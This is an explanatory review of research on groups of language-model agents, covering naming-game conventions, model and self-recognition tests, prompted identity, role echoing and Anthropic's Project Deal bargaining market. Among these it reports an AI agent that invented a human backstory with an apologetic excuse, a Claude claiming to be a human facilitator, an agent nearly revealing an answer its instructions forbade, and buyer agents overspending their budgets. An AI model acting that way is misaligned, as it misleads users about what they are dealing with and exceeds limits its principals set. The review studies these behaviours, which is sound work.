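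*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) argues that agreement of this kind no longer counts as a norm, because repeating the experiment can't produce a different result. This is right under the definition of a convention used here, an arbitrary choice that could have gone the other way. A large group of copies may appear to have negotiated a name when the model and the word list determined the outcome.

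### Groups that mix models

All the groups described so far were copies of one model. Flint Ashery and colleagues suggested mixed groups for later work, and *Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied them. In the main experiment, each group had eight agents from each of three models in the same family, one large, one medium and one small, such as Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. The names were meaningless strings like "fmhja". In each interaction, one agent said a name to another, and only the listener added it to its memory, which held 20 names. The prompt offered no reward and did not ask the agents to agree.

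Before each run, the researchers filled every agent's memory with a name assigned to its model. All the Opus agents, for example, remembered only "fmhja". The group so began in complete disagreement, and the name it settled on showed which model had prevailed.

In all seven families, the most capable model's name won most often over 108 runs, and the medium model's came second. The largest Gemma 4 model won 78% of its family's runs, compared with 33% expected by chance. In contests between two models, with 12 agents of each, Opus 5 beat Haiku 4.5 in 39 of 48 runs, and GPT-5 beat GPT-5 mini in 32 of 48. Haiku 4.5 had changed its position less than its partners in Ko and Geiping's debates, but none of those partners was a larger Claude.

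Minegishi and colleagues attribute the result to how strongly a model repeats the majority of its memory. With two names, if a share $m$ of the memory is one of them, the chance that the agent says it is roughly

$$m + w\,m(1-m)(2m-1).$$

An agent with $w=0$ says each name in proportion to its share of the agent's memory, and a higher $w$ makes the agent favour the most common name. If one name fills 60% of the memory, the largest Gemma 4 model ($w=3.44$) would say it 77% of the time and the smallest ($w=2.52$) 72%. A large model's agents therefore keep saying their own name for longer while the others pick it up, which is closer to stubbornness than to persuasion. This also fits the finding that memory length matters, since the largest Gemma model won only 42% of runs when a memory held six names and 83% when it held 20.

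The explanation is less certain than the result. The researchers estimated $w$ from the same runs it was meant to explain, and their estimates did not separate the large model from the medium one in the GPT, Claude and Gemini families.

Two comparisons bear on which differences between models matter. Among three Gemini Flash models from successive releases, the newest won most often, but Google does not publish their sizes, so the cause may be size rather than generation. Three models of similar size, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 2.5 32B and Qwen 3.5 27B, won 39%, 36% and 25% of runs, which is not far from chance. Qwen 2.5 won nearly as often as Gemma, although it is older and scores 69% on a standard knowledge test, compared with Gemma's 85%. Size may therefore matter more here than general ability. This was the only group with models from more than one developer, and it included just two, Google and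 Alibaba.

In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), agents from four model families played a different game, the stag hunt. Players do best if they all hunt the stag, but anyone who hunts it while the others hold back does badly. Without messages, the mixed group never all hunted the stag. When each agent could send one word beforehand, the agents quickly converged on "stag", which appeared in over 70% of cooperative messages, though nearly half of their attempts to cooperate still failed. The choice of "stag" was hardly arbitrary, because the word names the action. Less direct words such as "together" did not work as well.

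### Do the models already know the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may be reproducing research from their training data. They showed the original prompt to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether it resembled anything in social science. Most models identified a coordination game and said that the best move after a match was to repeat it. Fewer, though still many, predicted that everyone would converge. Someone watching the group can't tell whether its agents are working out a convention or reproducing what they know about such games.

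Barrie and Törnberg also point to a rule in the code that cuts an agent's list of words down to the last one that matched, which would make repeating that word trivial. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues answer that the rule is a normal part of the game and acts only within pairs, so it can't explain how different pairs come to agree. Minegishi and colleagues later offered a better answer by listing every name in every prompt and finding that their groups still agreed.

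In reply to the main objection, Flint Ashery and colleagues asked the models whether they were playing one opponent or a whole population. The models always answered one opponent. If agents believed this and stuck to the first name that worked, as the models recommended, different pairs would stick to different names, making it harder for the group to agree. The reply also cites the scripted minorities and the Llama 3.1 groups that dropped an agreed name. If the models were following a memorised script, they argue, the groups would have kept the name.

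Barrie and Törnberg show that the models can recognise the game. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that models would think of coordinating on their own, and it is weaker still because the prompt offers points for a match, as Anagnou and Salge note. But knowing that groups converge doesn't help an agent choose between Q and M, so this kind of leakage can't easily explain why Llama 3 groups chose M every time or why Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q.

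The reply shows that the outcome depends on what happens during the game, but not that the models' knowledge is irrelevant. A player who knew all about coordination games would also change names if its partners kept saying a different one, so the success of the scripted minorities is weaker evidence than the reply suggests. The dispute matters most to anyone who wants to use models as stand-ins for people. It matters less for predicting what groups of models will do, because the models still agree even if they draw on training data to do so.

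Models often recognize other experiments too. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) collected 576 social simulations and asked six recent models to infer the purpose of each from its instructions. The models were right in 65% of cases.

The order in which names are listed can be just as misleading. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran the naming game with open-weight models and at first showed every agent the names in the same order. The agents agreed quickly, apparently without negotiating. When each agent saw the names in its own order, seven of the eight models still reached agreement but took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long, and the eighth no longer agreed reliably. The original study shuffled its lists from the start, so this criticism does not apply to it.

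### Facebook's bots and Gibberlink

News stories about machines inventing secret languages describe something different from these conventions. The best-known case dates from 2017, when Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook trained programs to bargain over books, hats and balls. The programs first learned to imitate human negotiators, then practised against each other for a reward based on how good a deal they got. Their English decayed into lines such as "balls have zero to me to me to me", since the reward did not depend on whether a person could read the messages.

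The repetition may have carried information, such as how many items a program was requesting, or it may have been decay that didn't lower the score. The researchers wanted programs that could negotiate with people, so they changed the training to keep one program fixed while the other learned. Many reports wrongly said that Facebook had shut the programs down in alarm. Unlike a name agreed in the naming game, which exists only in the agents' records, the odd English had become part of the programs' weights.

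In a widely shared video of Gibberlink, a demonstration from February 2025, two voice agents on a phone call discover that they are both AI and switch from English to electronic chirps. The models invented none of this. Boris Starkov and Anton Pidkuiko built the switch at a hackathon in London. According to *Gibberlink*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, they gave each agent a tool and told it to use it once it realised that the other party was an AI and had agreed to switch. The software then ended the voice call and sent the messages through ggwave, an existing program that encodes data as sound.

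ElevenLabs, which supplied the voice agents, explains that the aim was to avoid the time and cost of producing human-like speech for a listener that doesn't need it. Its article *What happens when two AI voice assistants have a conversation?* quotes an employee who called the result a "custom protocol" and put the efficiency gain at 80%. People can't understand the chirps by ear, but anyone with ggwave can decode them. "Synchroil", a colour name that Claude and Grok came up with together, is a better candidate for a word that models invented, and they defined it in plain English.

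## Whether models can tell what they are talking to

Gibberlink worked only if each agent recognised that it was talking to another AI, but in most experiments neither model identifies itself. Interlocutor awareness, a model's ability to work out what kind of partner it has, covers at least three separate abilities: telling a model from a human, identifying a partner's model family (such as GPT or Claude), and recognising a copy of itself.

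### Telling a model from a human

Anthropic tested whether Claude models could pick out human writing, using internal transcripts from its coding tool, Claude Code. The researchers summarized each user message and wrote a description of the user. A model then turned each summary back into a full message, using the description and the assistant's earlier replies. The same model compared the real transcript with the imitation and estimated which one contained the human's messages.

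Accuracy at telling humans from models imitating them rose with capability across Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview's imitations also made better use of human habits, such as long file paths, natural typos and commands without explanation. Haiku 4.5 took many of these habits as signs of a machine. Anthropic concludes that models are learning to detect imitations faster than to write them.

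That may be right, but the test used the same model as writer and judge. If accuracy rises from, say, 60% for one model to 75% for the next, the newer model may be a better judge, or its imitations may be easier to spot. The quality of Mythos Preview's imitations makes the second explanation less likely, though that quality is an impression from reading them. A newer model might also be recognising its own habits, which wouldn't help it detect a model from another developer. Having each model judge every other model's imitations would help separate these explanations. The judge also knew that one of the two transcripts was fake, which a model in an ordinary conversation isn't told.

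*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of shared authorship for most of its judges. It uses 557 pairs of transcripts from an earlier experiment in which a person chatted with a human and an AI side by side for five minutes, then guessed which was which. Models read both transcripts and also guessed which was which.

| Judge | All pairs | AI without a persona | AI with a persona |
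|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.9% | 95.8% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% | 93.4% | 57.6% |
| Human | 54.6% | 68.5% | 39.9% |

A single extra system prompt gave the AI the persona of an introverted, nerdy student who was into internet culture. With this persona, the two models' judgments were close to guessing, and human judges picked the AI as the human 60% of the time. GPTZero, a commercial detector that relies on statistical patterns in text, scored 89.4% overall and performed well against the persona. But it scored only 59% on ELIZA, which Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 identified every time.

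The language models in the transcripts (GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and a Llama model) are older than the best judges, which may have been trained on those models' output. Newer models could be harder to detect. Haiku 4.5 scored 44.9% with reasoning on, which is probably too low to be bad luck. This fits Anthropic's observation that Haiku misreads human cues.

A strong model should therefore easily recognise two assistants without personas. When such a model still treats its partner as a person, this is most likely because nobody has asked it to check and its partner's messages arrive in the user slot, which suggests a human.

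### Naming the model family

In *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2025) tested nine models from five families: GPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral. One model answered a question. Another read the answer and chose a family from a list that also offered "Cannot Identify". Maths and coding problems tested whether reasoning patterns revealed the first model's family. News summaries and chat replies tested whether its style did, and questions about elections and moral situations tested whether the values it expressed (its "alignment preferences") did.

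GPT models were easiest to identify by style and reasoning, while Claude stood out more for its expressed values. In one example, DeepSeek R1 correctly attributed a news summary to Claude because of academic phrases such as "The document notes that". Llama 3.3 found the same summary concise and formal, and attributed it to Llama.

Choi and colleagues conclude that models reliably recognise their own family. Their main measure is the F1 score. If $P$ is the share of a model's "GPT" answers that are correct, and $R$ is the share of GPT texts that it labels "GPT", then

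$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

GPT models scored 0.37 on their own family in maths, barely above the 0.36 they would get by answering "GPT" every time. Two of the nine models were GPT models, so that strategy would give a recall of 1 and a precision of 2/9. In a separate check, GPT models scored 0.34 on their own family and no more than 0.02 on any other, as we would expect if they answered "GPT" to almost everything. Their apparent self-recognition could be little more than a tendency to give that answer.

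The evidence for Claude is better. In the same check, Claude models scored 0.42 on Claude and 0.41 on GPT, while guessing randomly between those two names would give about 0.31 for each. Telling generations apart was much harder, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet never correctly named Claude 3.5 Haiku from its code.

Accuracy was 33.8% when the target model came out before the identifying model's training data ended, and 14.9% when it came out later. Random guessing among the six options would give about 17%. Choi and colleagues take this as evidence that models learn each other's styles from training data. That is plausible, but the training data for GPT-4o mini and both Llama models ended before any of the nine targets came out, so their results count only towards the lower figure. These three models may be worse at the task, which would also lower that figure.

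The researchers also let models question each other for up to three turns, without asking about identity directly. Most identified their partner more often as the conversation went on, but GPT and Claude models did not improve consistently.

Text contains enough information to identify its author more reliably than this. A classifier trained in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) distinguished models with over 98% accuracy, and it mistook OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B for the larger GPT-OSS-120B only 5% of the time. Longer conversations made the task harder. In 24-turn conversations between a small Qwen model and GPT-4.1 nano, the classifier scored 0.88 on the opening three turns and 0.775 on stretches after the sixth turn, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. This may be because the models pick up each other's habits, as Haiku's debating partners did with bold type.

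### Recognising a copy

*Know Thyself?* (2025) tested ten models by asking whether they had written a given text. They rarely said yes, and most scored below the study's baseline of 90%, which a model would get by always answering no if one text in ten were its own. This is almost the opposite of the GPT models' tendency to say they wrote every text.

St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, attribute such disagreements largely to test format. In tests of up to 21 models, the models were more accurate when they compared two texts than when they judged one alone. They were also more accurate when the text appeared in a user's message than when it appeared as the assistant's own earlier reply. When a model talks to a copy of itself, the copy's words arrive as user messages, which should help, but the model has no second partner to compare the copy with.

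Models also tended to claim as their own whichever text they thought was better. They were nearly always right when the other text came from a much weaker model, but did worse than chance when it came from a stronger one. Quality doesn't explain all of their accuracy, though. St. Amand and colleagues estimated accuracy for pairs of models with the same rating from human voters. When both texts appeared in a user's message, 21 of the 23 configurations tested were still above chance, 17 of them clearly.

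A model may also react to its own words without being able to say that they are its own. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that models with assistant training become noticeably more certain of their next words when they wrote the input. They can also report that someone else wrote part of their reply, but they do so through a separate mechanism that operates only immediately before they are asked to judge. If a copy's messages also make a model more certain of its next words, this could be one reason self-play becomes repetitive.

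*Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) describes the test closest to a real conversation. A model questions an unknown partner, which is either a copy of itself or a different model instructed to imitate it. The distinguishing score averages the model's accuracy with copies and its accuracy with imitators, so 0.5 is chance.

| Model | Distinguishing score |
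|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.51 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.51 |
| Mistral Large | 0.45 |

GPT-5.4 was barely above chance at recognising a copy, yet it was the best imitator and fooled other models 91% of the time. The strong judges did better with more turns. When Gemini imitated Opus, Opus was right in 40% of trials with one turn and 90% with three or more. But when Gemini could first question a real instance of Opus, its imitation was almost indistinguishable from the original.

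Models asked about style, identity and self-reflection more often than about maths, science or logic, but the answers to such questions can mislead them. In one trial, Gemini, pretending to be Claude, said that an earlier answer of its own had been "theatrical false depth". Opus thought this was exactly what a reflective Claude would say. It admitted that the perfect fit made it almost more suspicious, but still concluded that it was talking to a copy of itself.

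### Telling a model who its partner is

Choi and colleagues also tested what models do when the prompt names their partner. In one experiment, a "sender" explained a maths problem to a "solver" that never saw the original question. Telling the sender which model the solver was raised the solver's accuracy by up to 10% for weaker models such as Mistral 7B, but made little difference for strong ones. Senders seem to have adapted to their partner's ability. However, OpenAI's o4-mini gave Mistral such detailed help that it nearly revealed the answer, which its instructions forbade, so part of the gain may have come from leaks.

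In another experiment, models answered questions for a judge, with and without knowing the judge's name. Most did better when they knew it, which could be a problem for developers who use one model to train or grade another. The individual comparisons are noisy because each used only 100 questions. The score for each pair is the ratio of wins for the answer written for a known judge to all other outcomes, including ties. Because ties lower the score and chance alone could easily produce anything from about 0.67 to 1.5, DeepSeek's score of 0.63 when it judged itself is weak evidence that knowing the judge made its answers worse.

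Knowing the target's name did not make models significantly better at getting it to break its safety rules. Models that adapted more to judges tended to gain more from knowing the name, but the correlation was only 0.39.

### Playing against "yourself"

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, told models that their opponent was either "another AI agent" or the model itself. They used a public goods game, in which players choose how much to put into a shared pot. In each of 20 rounds, both players received 10 points and contributed any number of them. The software multiplied the pot by 1.6 and split it equally, so a player's gain was

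$$(10-C)+\frac{1.6\,T}{2},$$

where $C$ is that player's contribution and $T$ is the total. Each point contributed returns 0.8 to each player. If both contribute everything, both gain 16. If neither contributes, both gain 10. If only one contributes everything, that player gains 8 and the other gains 18. A player therefore always earns more in a single round by keeping its points, whatever the other does.

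The first two experiments paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3, so any prompt that told a model it was playing itself was false. The system prompt also told each model to prioritise collective welfare, told it to prioritise its own payoff, or gave neither instruction. The table shows how contributions changed when models were told they were playing themselves, in games where both players had the same kind of prompt.

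| Model | Collective, exp. 1 | Neutral, exp. 1 | Selfish, exp. 1 | Collective, exp. 2 | Neutral, exp. 2 | Selfish, exp. 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | +0.51 | +2.98 | −0.47 | +0.30 | +0.15 |
| Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | +0.47 | +3.25 | −0.26 | +0.18 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 | −1.10 | +0.19 | +1.96 | +0.35 | −0.17 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 | −2.83 | +0.11 | +2.64 | −0.08 | −0.40 | −0.63 |

In the first experiment, models contributed less under the collective prompt and more under the selfish one. The selfish result makes some sense, because if a copy is likely to make the same choice, contributing everything gives each player 16 points instead of 10. The collective result is harder to explain. Long and Teplica suggest that the possibility of defection may have led models to contribute less.

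A simpler possibility is that the opponent's name weakened the other instructions. This would lower contributions under the collective prompt, raise them under the selfish one and barely change them under the neutral one, which matches the table. The order of the instructions could have contributed, because the anonymous version put the one about collective welfare or self-interest first, while the named version put it after the opponent's name.

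The second experiment reworded the prompts, dropped the reminders of the opponent's identity and no longer asked for reasoning before each move. For the pairings in the table, most of the effect disappeared and some of it changed direction, though Long and Teplica describe it as slightly less pronounced. The reminders may have mattered, since in the first experiment Sonnet 4 sometimes attributed them to a human and in one game complained about "the SEVENTH reminder".

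The third experiment used four real copies of one model. With the collective prompt, Sonnet 4 now contributed up to nearly 2.5 points more per round when told that it was playing itself, and Llama 4 up to 1.5 more. With the selfish prompt, Qwen3 gave more and Llama 4 less. GPT-4o showed no reliable change under any prompt. In the second and third experiments, the anonymous prompt also described a game "against" another AI, while the named prompt described one "with" the named model, which sounds friendlier. The experiments suggest that a few words about the opponent can change how a model plays, but they don't establish that models have a consistent attitude towards copies of themselves. A control prompt naming a different model would have helped.

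### False labels

In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) compared true and false names directly. They put 9 to 25 agents from up to five model families into groups that had to elect a leader or agree on whom to remove. In each round, every agent voted and sent a message to two others. No agent gained anything by supporting its own family.

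When agents could see each other's family names, they formed factions along those lines. The researchers scored how closely the factions matched the labels, from about 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical). In leader elections, groups with true labels scored 0.24 to 0.53, and groups with shuffled labels scored 0.18 to 0.35 against the false names. Agents also formed factions when colours replaced the family names. Showing the labels also cut the success rate from 96% to 81%.

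Without labels, the score for true families was never above 0.08. The agents either failed to recognise their own family from its messages or did not act on it. True labels produced somewhat stronger factions than false ones in the elections, perhaps because models from one family tend to agree anyway. But a visible label mattered far more than what the agents could infer from each other's writing.

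### The Claude that claimed to be human

Models can also be wrong about themselves. The copy of Claude Opus 4.5 that claimed to be human in the February survey did so late in the conversation, in a message that began with a label for the human's turn and a note that the conversation was finished. The model then claimed to be a human facilitator who had been on the other side of the conversation throughout. One of the researchers later continued the transcript and asked whether the model had been human. It said yes, but when told to answer directly whether it was a human or Claude, it said Claude.

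A reader of the survey suggested the chat format was the cause. Claude models appear to learn from transcripts that label each user message as coming from a human. The preceding text sounded final, so the model may have continued the transcript and written a closing comment from an imagined human. The relay then passed this comment along as an ordinary message. The model that replied seemed to treat its partner as the human, telling it, "it was you. A person."

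The format explanation fits the first claim well, since a model trying to pass as human would have no reason to begin with a formatting label. The later "yes" adds little evidence, because the question was leading and the model had already made the claim in the conversation. A user who received that answer would still have been misled. The researcher had seen such a claim only once, so it hardly counts as an attractor state. However, an agent arranging a dog visit has also invented a human life for itself.

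### Taking over the partner's role

Shekkizhar and colleagues found a related mistake, echoing, in simulated sales talks. One customer agent began offering a hotel package as if it worked for the hotel, an error that a human customer would probably have noticed. The hotel's agent accepted the proposal without correcting it.

The setting made a large difference. GPT-4o echoed in 58% of car sales, 25% of hotel bookings and 17% of supply-chain deals, while Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed between 64% and 73% in all three. In conversations between a doctor and a patient, most models did not echo. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that the doctor's authority keeps the roles apart. Echoing may also be harder to detect when both sides are discussing the same symptoms.

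Reasoning reduced echoing only slightly, from an average of 37.7% to about 33%, whether the effort was low, medium or high. Reminding agents of their role every few turns disrupted the conversation.

The researchers report that 93% of conversations ended in a completed deal, and they warn that completion rates can hide echoing. The warning is sound, but they looked for echoing only in completed deals, so their figures can't show whether echoing makes a deal more likely to fail.

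The most effective remedy was to make each agent fill in two fields with every reply, one for its role and one for its message. The software passed on only the message. Echoing fell to about 9%, perhaps because each agent had to restate its role before writing its message. This figure covers only GPT and Claude Sonnet models, because the Gemini models could not combine the format with their tools. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the excluded models, had echoed more than any other model.

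## Stronger and weaker models bargaining with each other

The simulated sales talks counted agents that slipped into the wrong role, but did not measure how good a deal each side got. An agent that stays in its role can still pay too much. Prices show how well each side did, because every extra dollar the seller's agent gets comes from the buyer. The best evidence is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a week-long market in December 2025 in which copies of Claude traded the real belongings of the company's employees.

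### Four versions of one market

Sixty-nine employees in San Francisco took part. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. The answers went into the agent's system prompt, and each agent had $100 to spend. The agents met in a channel on Slack, a workplace chat program, and bargained without consulting the people they represented. Software selected them at random to list an item, make an offer or close a deal.

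Anthropic ran four versions of this market at once. In two, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The two models are from the same generation but differ in size, with Haiku the smallest in Anthropic's range, so the experiment cannot show whether a newer model would out-bargain an older one. Participants learned which market was real only after a final survey. It was one of the all-Opus markets, where the agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and participants then met to hand over the goods.

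### What the larger model was worth

The same people took part in every market, so Anthropic could compare a person's results under Opus with the same person's results under Haiku. This cancels out differences in what people owned, which matter because someone selling a bicycle may make more deals than someone selling old paperbacks, whichever model represents them. People completed 2.07 more deals on average with Opus, a gap that chance alone would produce about once in a thousand tries. The gap is large, since the real market's 186 deals come to about 5.4 per person, counting both purchases and sales.

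Prices need a similar comparison for each item. Anthropic fitted an equation of this form to all 782 deals in the four markets:

$$\text{price} = \text{item} + \text{market} + 2.68\,S - 2.45\,B.$$

Here "item" is the item's usual price, "market" adjusts for differences between the markets, $S$ is 1 if the seller's agent was Opus and 0 if it was Haiku, and $B$ is the same for the buyer's agent. The all-Opus markets don't measure the effect of changing the model, but they help estimate each item's usual price. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12, so each effect is about a fifth of a typical price.

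The equation implies these prices for the same item, relative to a deal between two Haiku agents:

| Seller | Buyer | Price difference |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | Haiku | 0 |
| Opus | Haiku | +$2.68 |
| Haiku | Opus | −$2.45 |
| Opus | Opus | +$0.23 |

If both sides upgrade to Opus, the price hardly moves, so Opus's price advantage depends on the other side using a weaker model. Opus users' extra deals may also have come partly at the expense of Haiku users. The real market, where everyone had Opus, produced slightly fewer deals than the average of 199 in the other three, although one of those was also all Opus.

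Opus agents sold to Haiku agents for an average of $24.18 and to each other for $18.63. The $5.55 gap is more than twice the equation's estimate of the effect of the buyer's model. The averages cover different items, so some of the gap may be only because Haiku agents bought more expensive things.

Although the models were randomly assigned, the agents chose whom to deal with. Anthropic notes that the estimated price effects may therefore be too high if Opus was better at finding promising deals. Finding the keenest buyer helps a user as much as haggling well does, but it is a different skill. A narrower check compared 44 items that sold in both mixed markets, once through an Opus seller and once through a Haiku seller. The Opus sellers got $3.64 more per item on average.

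### A broken bicycle and a ruby

One item was a folding bicycle, about ten years old and in need of repair. The buyer was an employee called Rowan, who had asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. In a market where every agent was an Opus model, Rowan's agent said it would take any bike and had up to $100 to spend. The seller's agent asked for $75, Rowan's agent offered $55, and they agreed on $65. In another market, a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle to Rowan for $38.

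The $27 gap is ten times the average seller effect, so the bicycle is not a typical example. Opus did not bargain especially well as the buyer either, since the cowboy revealed its whole budget before anyone had named a price.

The sale of a lab-grown ruby is a clearer example of how opening prices can create the difference. Opus opened at $60, and competing buyers pushed the price up to $65. Haiku opened at $40, and a buyer bargained it down to $35. The opening prices accounted for $20 of the $30 gap.

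### What the users noticed

Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage. Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the ratings averaged 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. But if one end of the scale meant unfair to the buyer and the other meant unfair to the seller, Haiku's expensive purchases and cheap sales would cancel out in its average. Opus users were also 0.217 points more satisfied on a seven-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

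Participants also ranked their results from the four markets without knowing which models had produced them. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. This difference is not statistically significant, but in a group this small, at least 20 people would have had to prefer Opus to reach significance. The survey could therefore have missed a moderate preference.

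It would not be very surprising if people failed to notice the price disadvantage, which comes to perhaps $13 over the week, at about $2.50 a deal and five deals each. Someone who sells a bicycle for $38 does not ordinarily see that it sold for $65 in another market. A good price also isn't enough to make someone happy with a purchase. For example, one agent bought its user the exact model of snowboard he already owned.

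### Tough and friendly instructions

Some participants told their agents to negotiate hard, while others worried about seeming like hagglers to their colleagues. Aggressive instructions made no significant difference to whether an item sold. Sellers who gave such instructions got about $6 more per item, but they had named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After adjusting for this, Anthropic estimated the remaining effect at about $1. Buyers who gave aggressive instructions paid 56 cents more. Neither difference was significant.

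These results don't fully support Anthropic's claim that model quality mattered much more than prompting. The figures for aggressive buyers imply a margin of error of nearly $4 either way, so aggressive instructions might have saved them $3 per item, more than having Opus did. People also chose their own instructions, whereas the software assigned the models at random.

A sequel published in September, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), gives better support for the claim. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude briefly about their tastes, and their agents traded the books. The researchers then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model again affected outcomes more than the instructions did. However, agents told to be tough and unsparing seem to have done slightly better, according to 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？*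 (2026), a Chinese report that relays the Financial Times. Some of the more cooperative agents knowingly accepted books their users had ranked lower so that everyone would go home with one.

The agents in Project Swap often knew too little about their users' preferences to serve them well. Participants ranked ten books, and an agent's ranking agreed with its user's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for a five-minute chat, and attributes most of the market's shortcomings to missing information rather than poor trading.

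Instructions mattered more in a competition where entrants wrote the prompts. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 180,000 negotiations between the entrants' agents. Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warm agents consistently did better. Aggressive agents sometimes won strong terms, but more of their negotiations ended without a deal. This need not contradict Project Deal, because entrants who refine a prompt to win probably produce bigger differences in behaviour than employees who mention a preference in an interview.

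### The dog visit

One employee in Project Deal had an agent that offered a free day with her dog, and another employee's agent took an interest. The two agents discussed the visit at surprising length. One wrote, "I am FINALLY circling back", and claimed that life had been busy since it moved into a new place, where it now had "a whole conversation-starting chair situation". It had made up these details. The agents eventually agreed on a date, and the two employees and the dog met as planned.

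Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing a human on the internet instead of fully taking on its position as an agent. The setting encouraged that, because the agent was writing on a person's behalf in the kind of marketplace people usually use. The message also reads like an apology for a late reply. The software chose agents at random, which may have caused any delay, and the agent gave the kind of excuse a person would.

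Another agent in the same experiment was open about being an AI. Its user, Mikaela, had told it to buy itself a gift for under $5. It offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls and explained that they were for Claude. The seller's agent expressed delight that they were going to "a fellow Claude". Mikaela's instruction had put the model's identity into the prompt, which may be enough to stop a model from inventing a human life. Both deals led to real handovers or visits, so both apparently came from the all-Opus market, which would make the invented move the stronger model's mistake.

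### Bargaining across developers

All the agents in Project Deal were Claude models. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. They bargained over real products, such as phones, cars and homes. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The buyer had a budget, and the two agents had up to 30 rounds to agree.

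Stronger models generally got better prices here too. OpenAI's o3 won the biggest discounts as a buyer and gave the smallest as a seller, while the much older GPT-3.5 did worst in both roles. To estimate what a weak agent costs its user, Zhu and colleagues compared deals between two copies of DeepSeek-R1 with deals in which a weaker model replaced one of the copies.

| Weaker model | Price when it sells to R1 | Price when it buys from R1 |
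|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −14.1% | +2.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −7.6% | +2.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | −6.9% | +1.1% |

The first column measures the reduction in price, although Zhu and colleagues describe it as a loss of earnings. The seller's profit falls by a larger percentage. When R1 sold to R1, the average discount was 6.11%, which would leave a profit of $18.89 on an item that retails for $100 and cost the seller $75. When GPT-3.5 sold to R1, the average discount was 17.35%, which would leave $7.65, about 60% less. Houses also affect the percentages in the table far more than phones do, because the average payment was about $1.4 million.

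A weak seller lost much more than a weak buyer, whereas in Project Deal the two disadvantages were nearly equal. The published retail price may explain the difference. It gives even a weak buyer a reference point, while a weak seller can still concede down to cost and sometimes below it. The second-hand rubies and bicycles in Project Deal had no list price.

These comparisons mix differences in developer, generation and size. Zhu and colleagues isolated size by testing six versions of Qwen2.5, with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. The larger versions got better prices in both roles, against each other and against R1. That agrees with Project Deal, but *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found no consistently strong link between size and bargaining performance. In its tests, buyers who faced a monopoly did worse whichever model they used, so a better model cannot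 always make up for a weak position.

Besides a good price, users want an agent that closes deals and stays within budget. GPT-4o mini had the highest profit per sale but closed too few deals to earn the most overall. Some buyer agents exceeded their budgets. Qwen2.5 7B did so in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, compared with 2.7% for o3 and 0.4% for GPT-4o mini. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer who had $500 to spend on an iPhone and whose agent agreed to pay $900.

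When budgets were generous, several buyer agents revealed what they could spend, as Rowan's cowboy did, and then paid more than the retail price. Discounts were nearly nine points larger under the tightest budgets than under the loosest. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that agents with money to spare bargain less. That is probably part of the reason, but any deal within a tight budget has to include a large discount, however hard the agent bargains.

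### Opening high and conceding slowly

Newer experiments help explain how some models get better prices. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,000 negotiations among five leading models. Each side had a private limit. If a seller will take as little as $60 and a buyer will pay up to $100, they have a surplus of $40 to divide, and a price of $90 gives the seller three quarters of it. The models made binding offers through a separate tool, which kept those offers distinct from prices mentioned in conversation.

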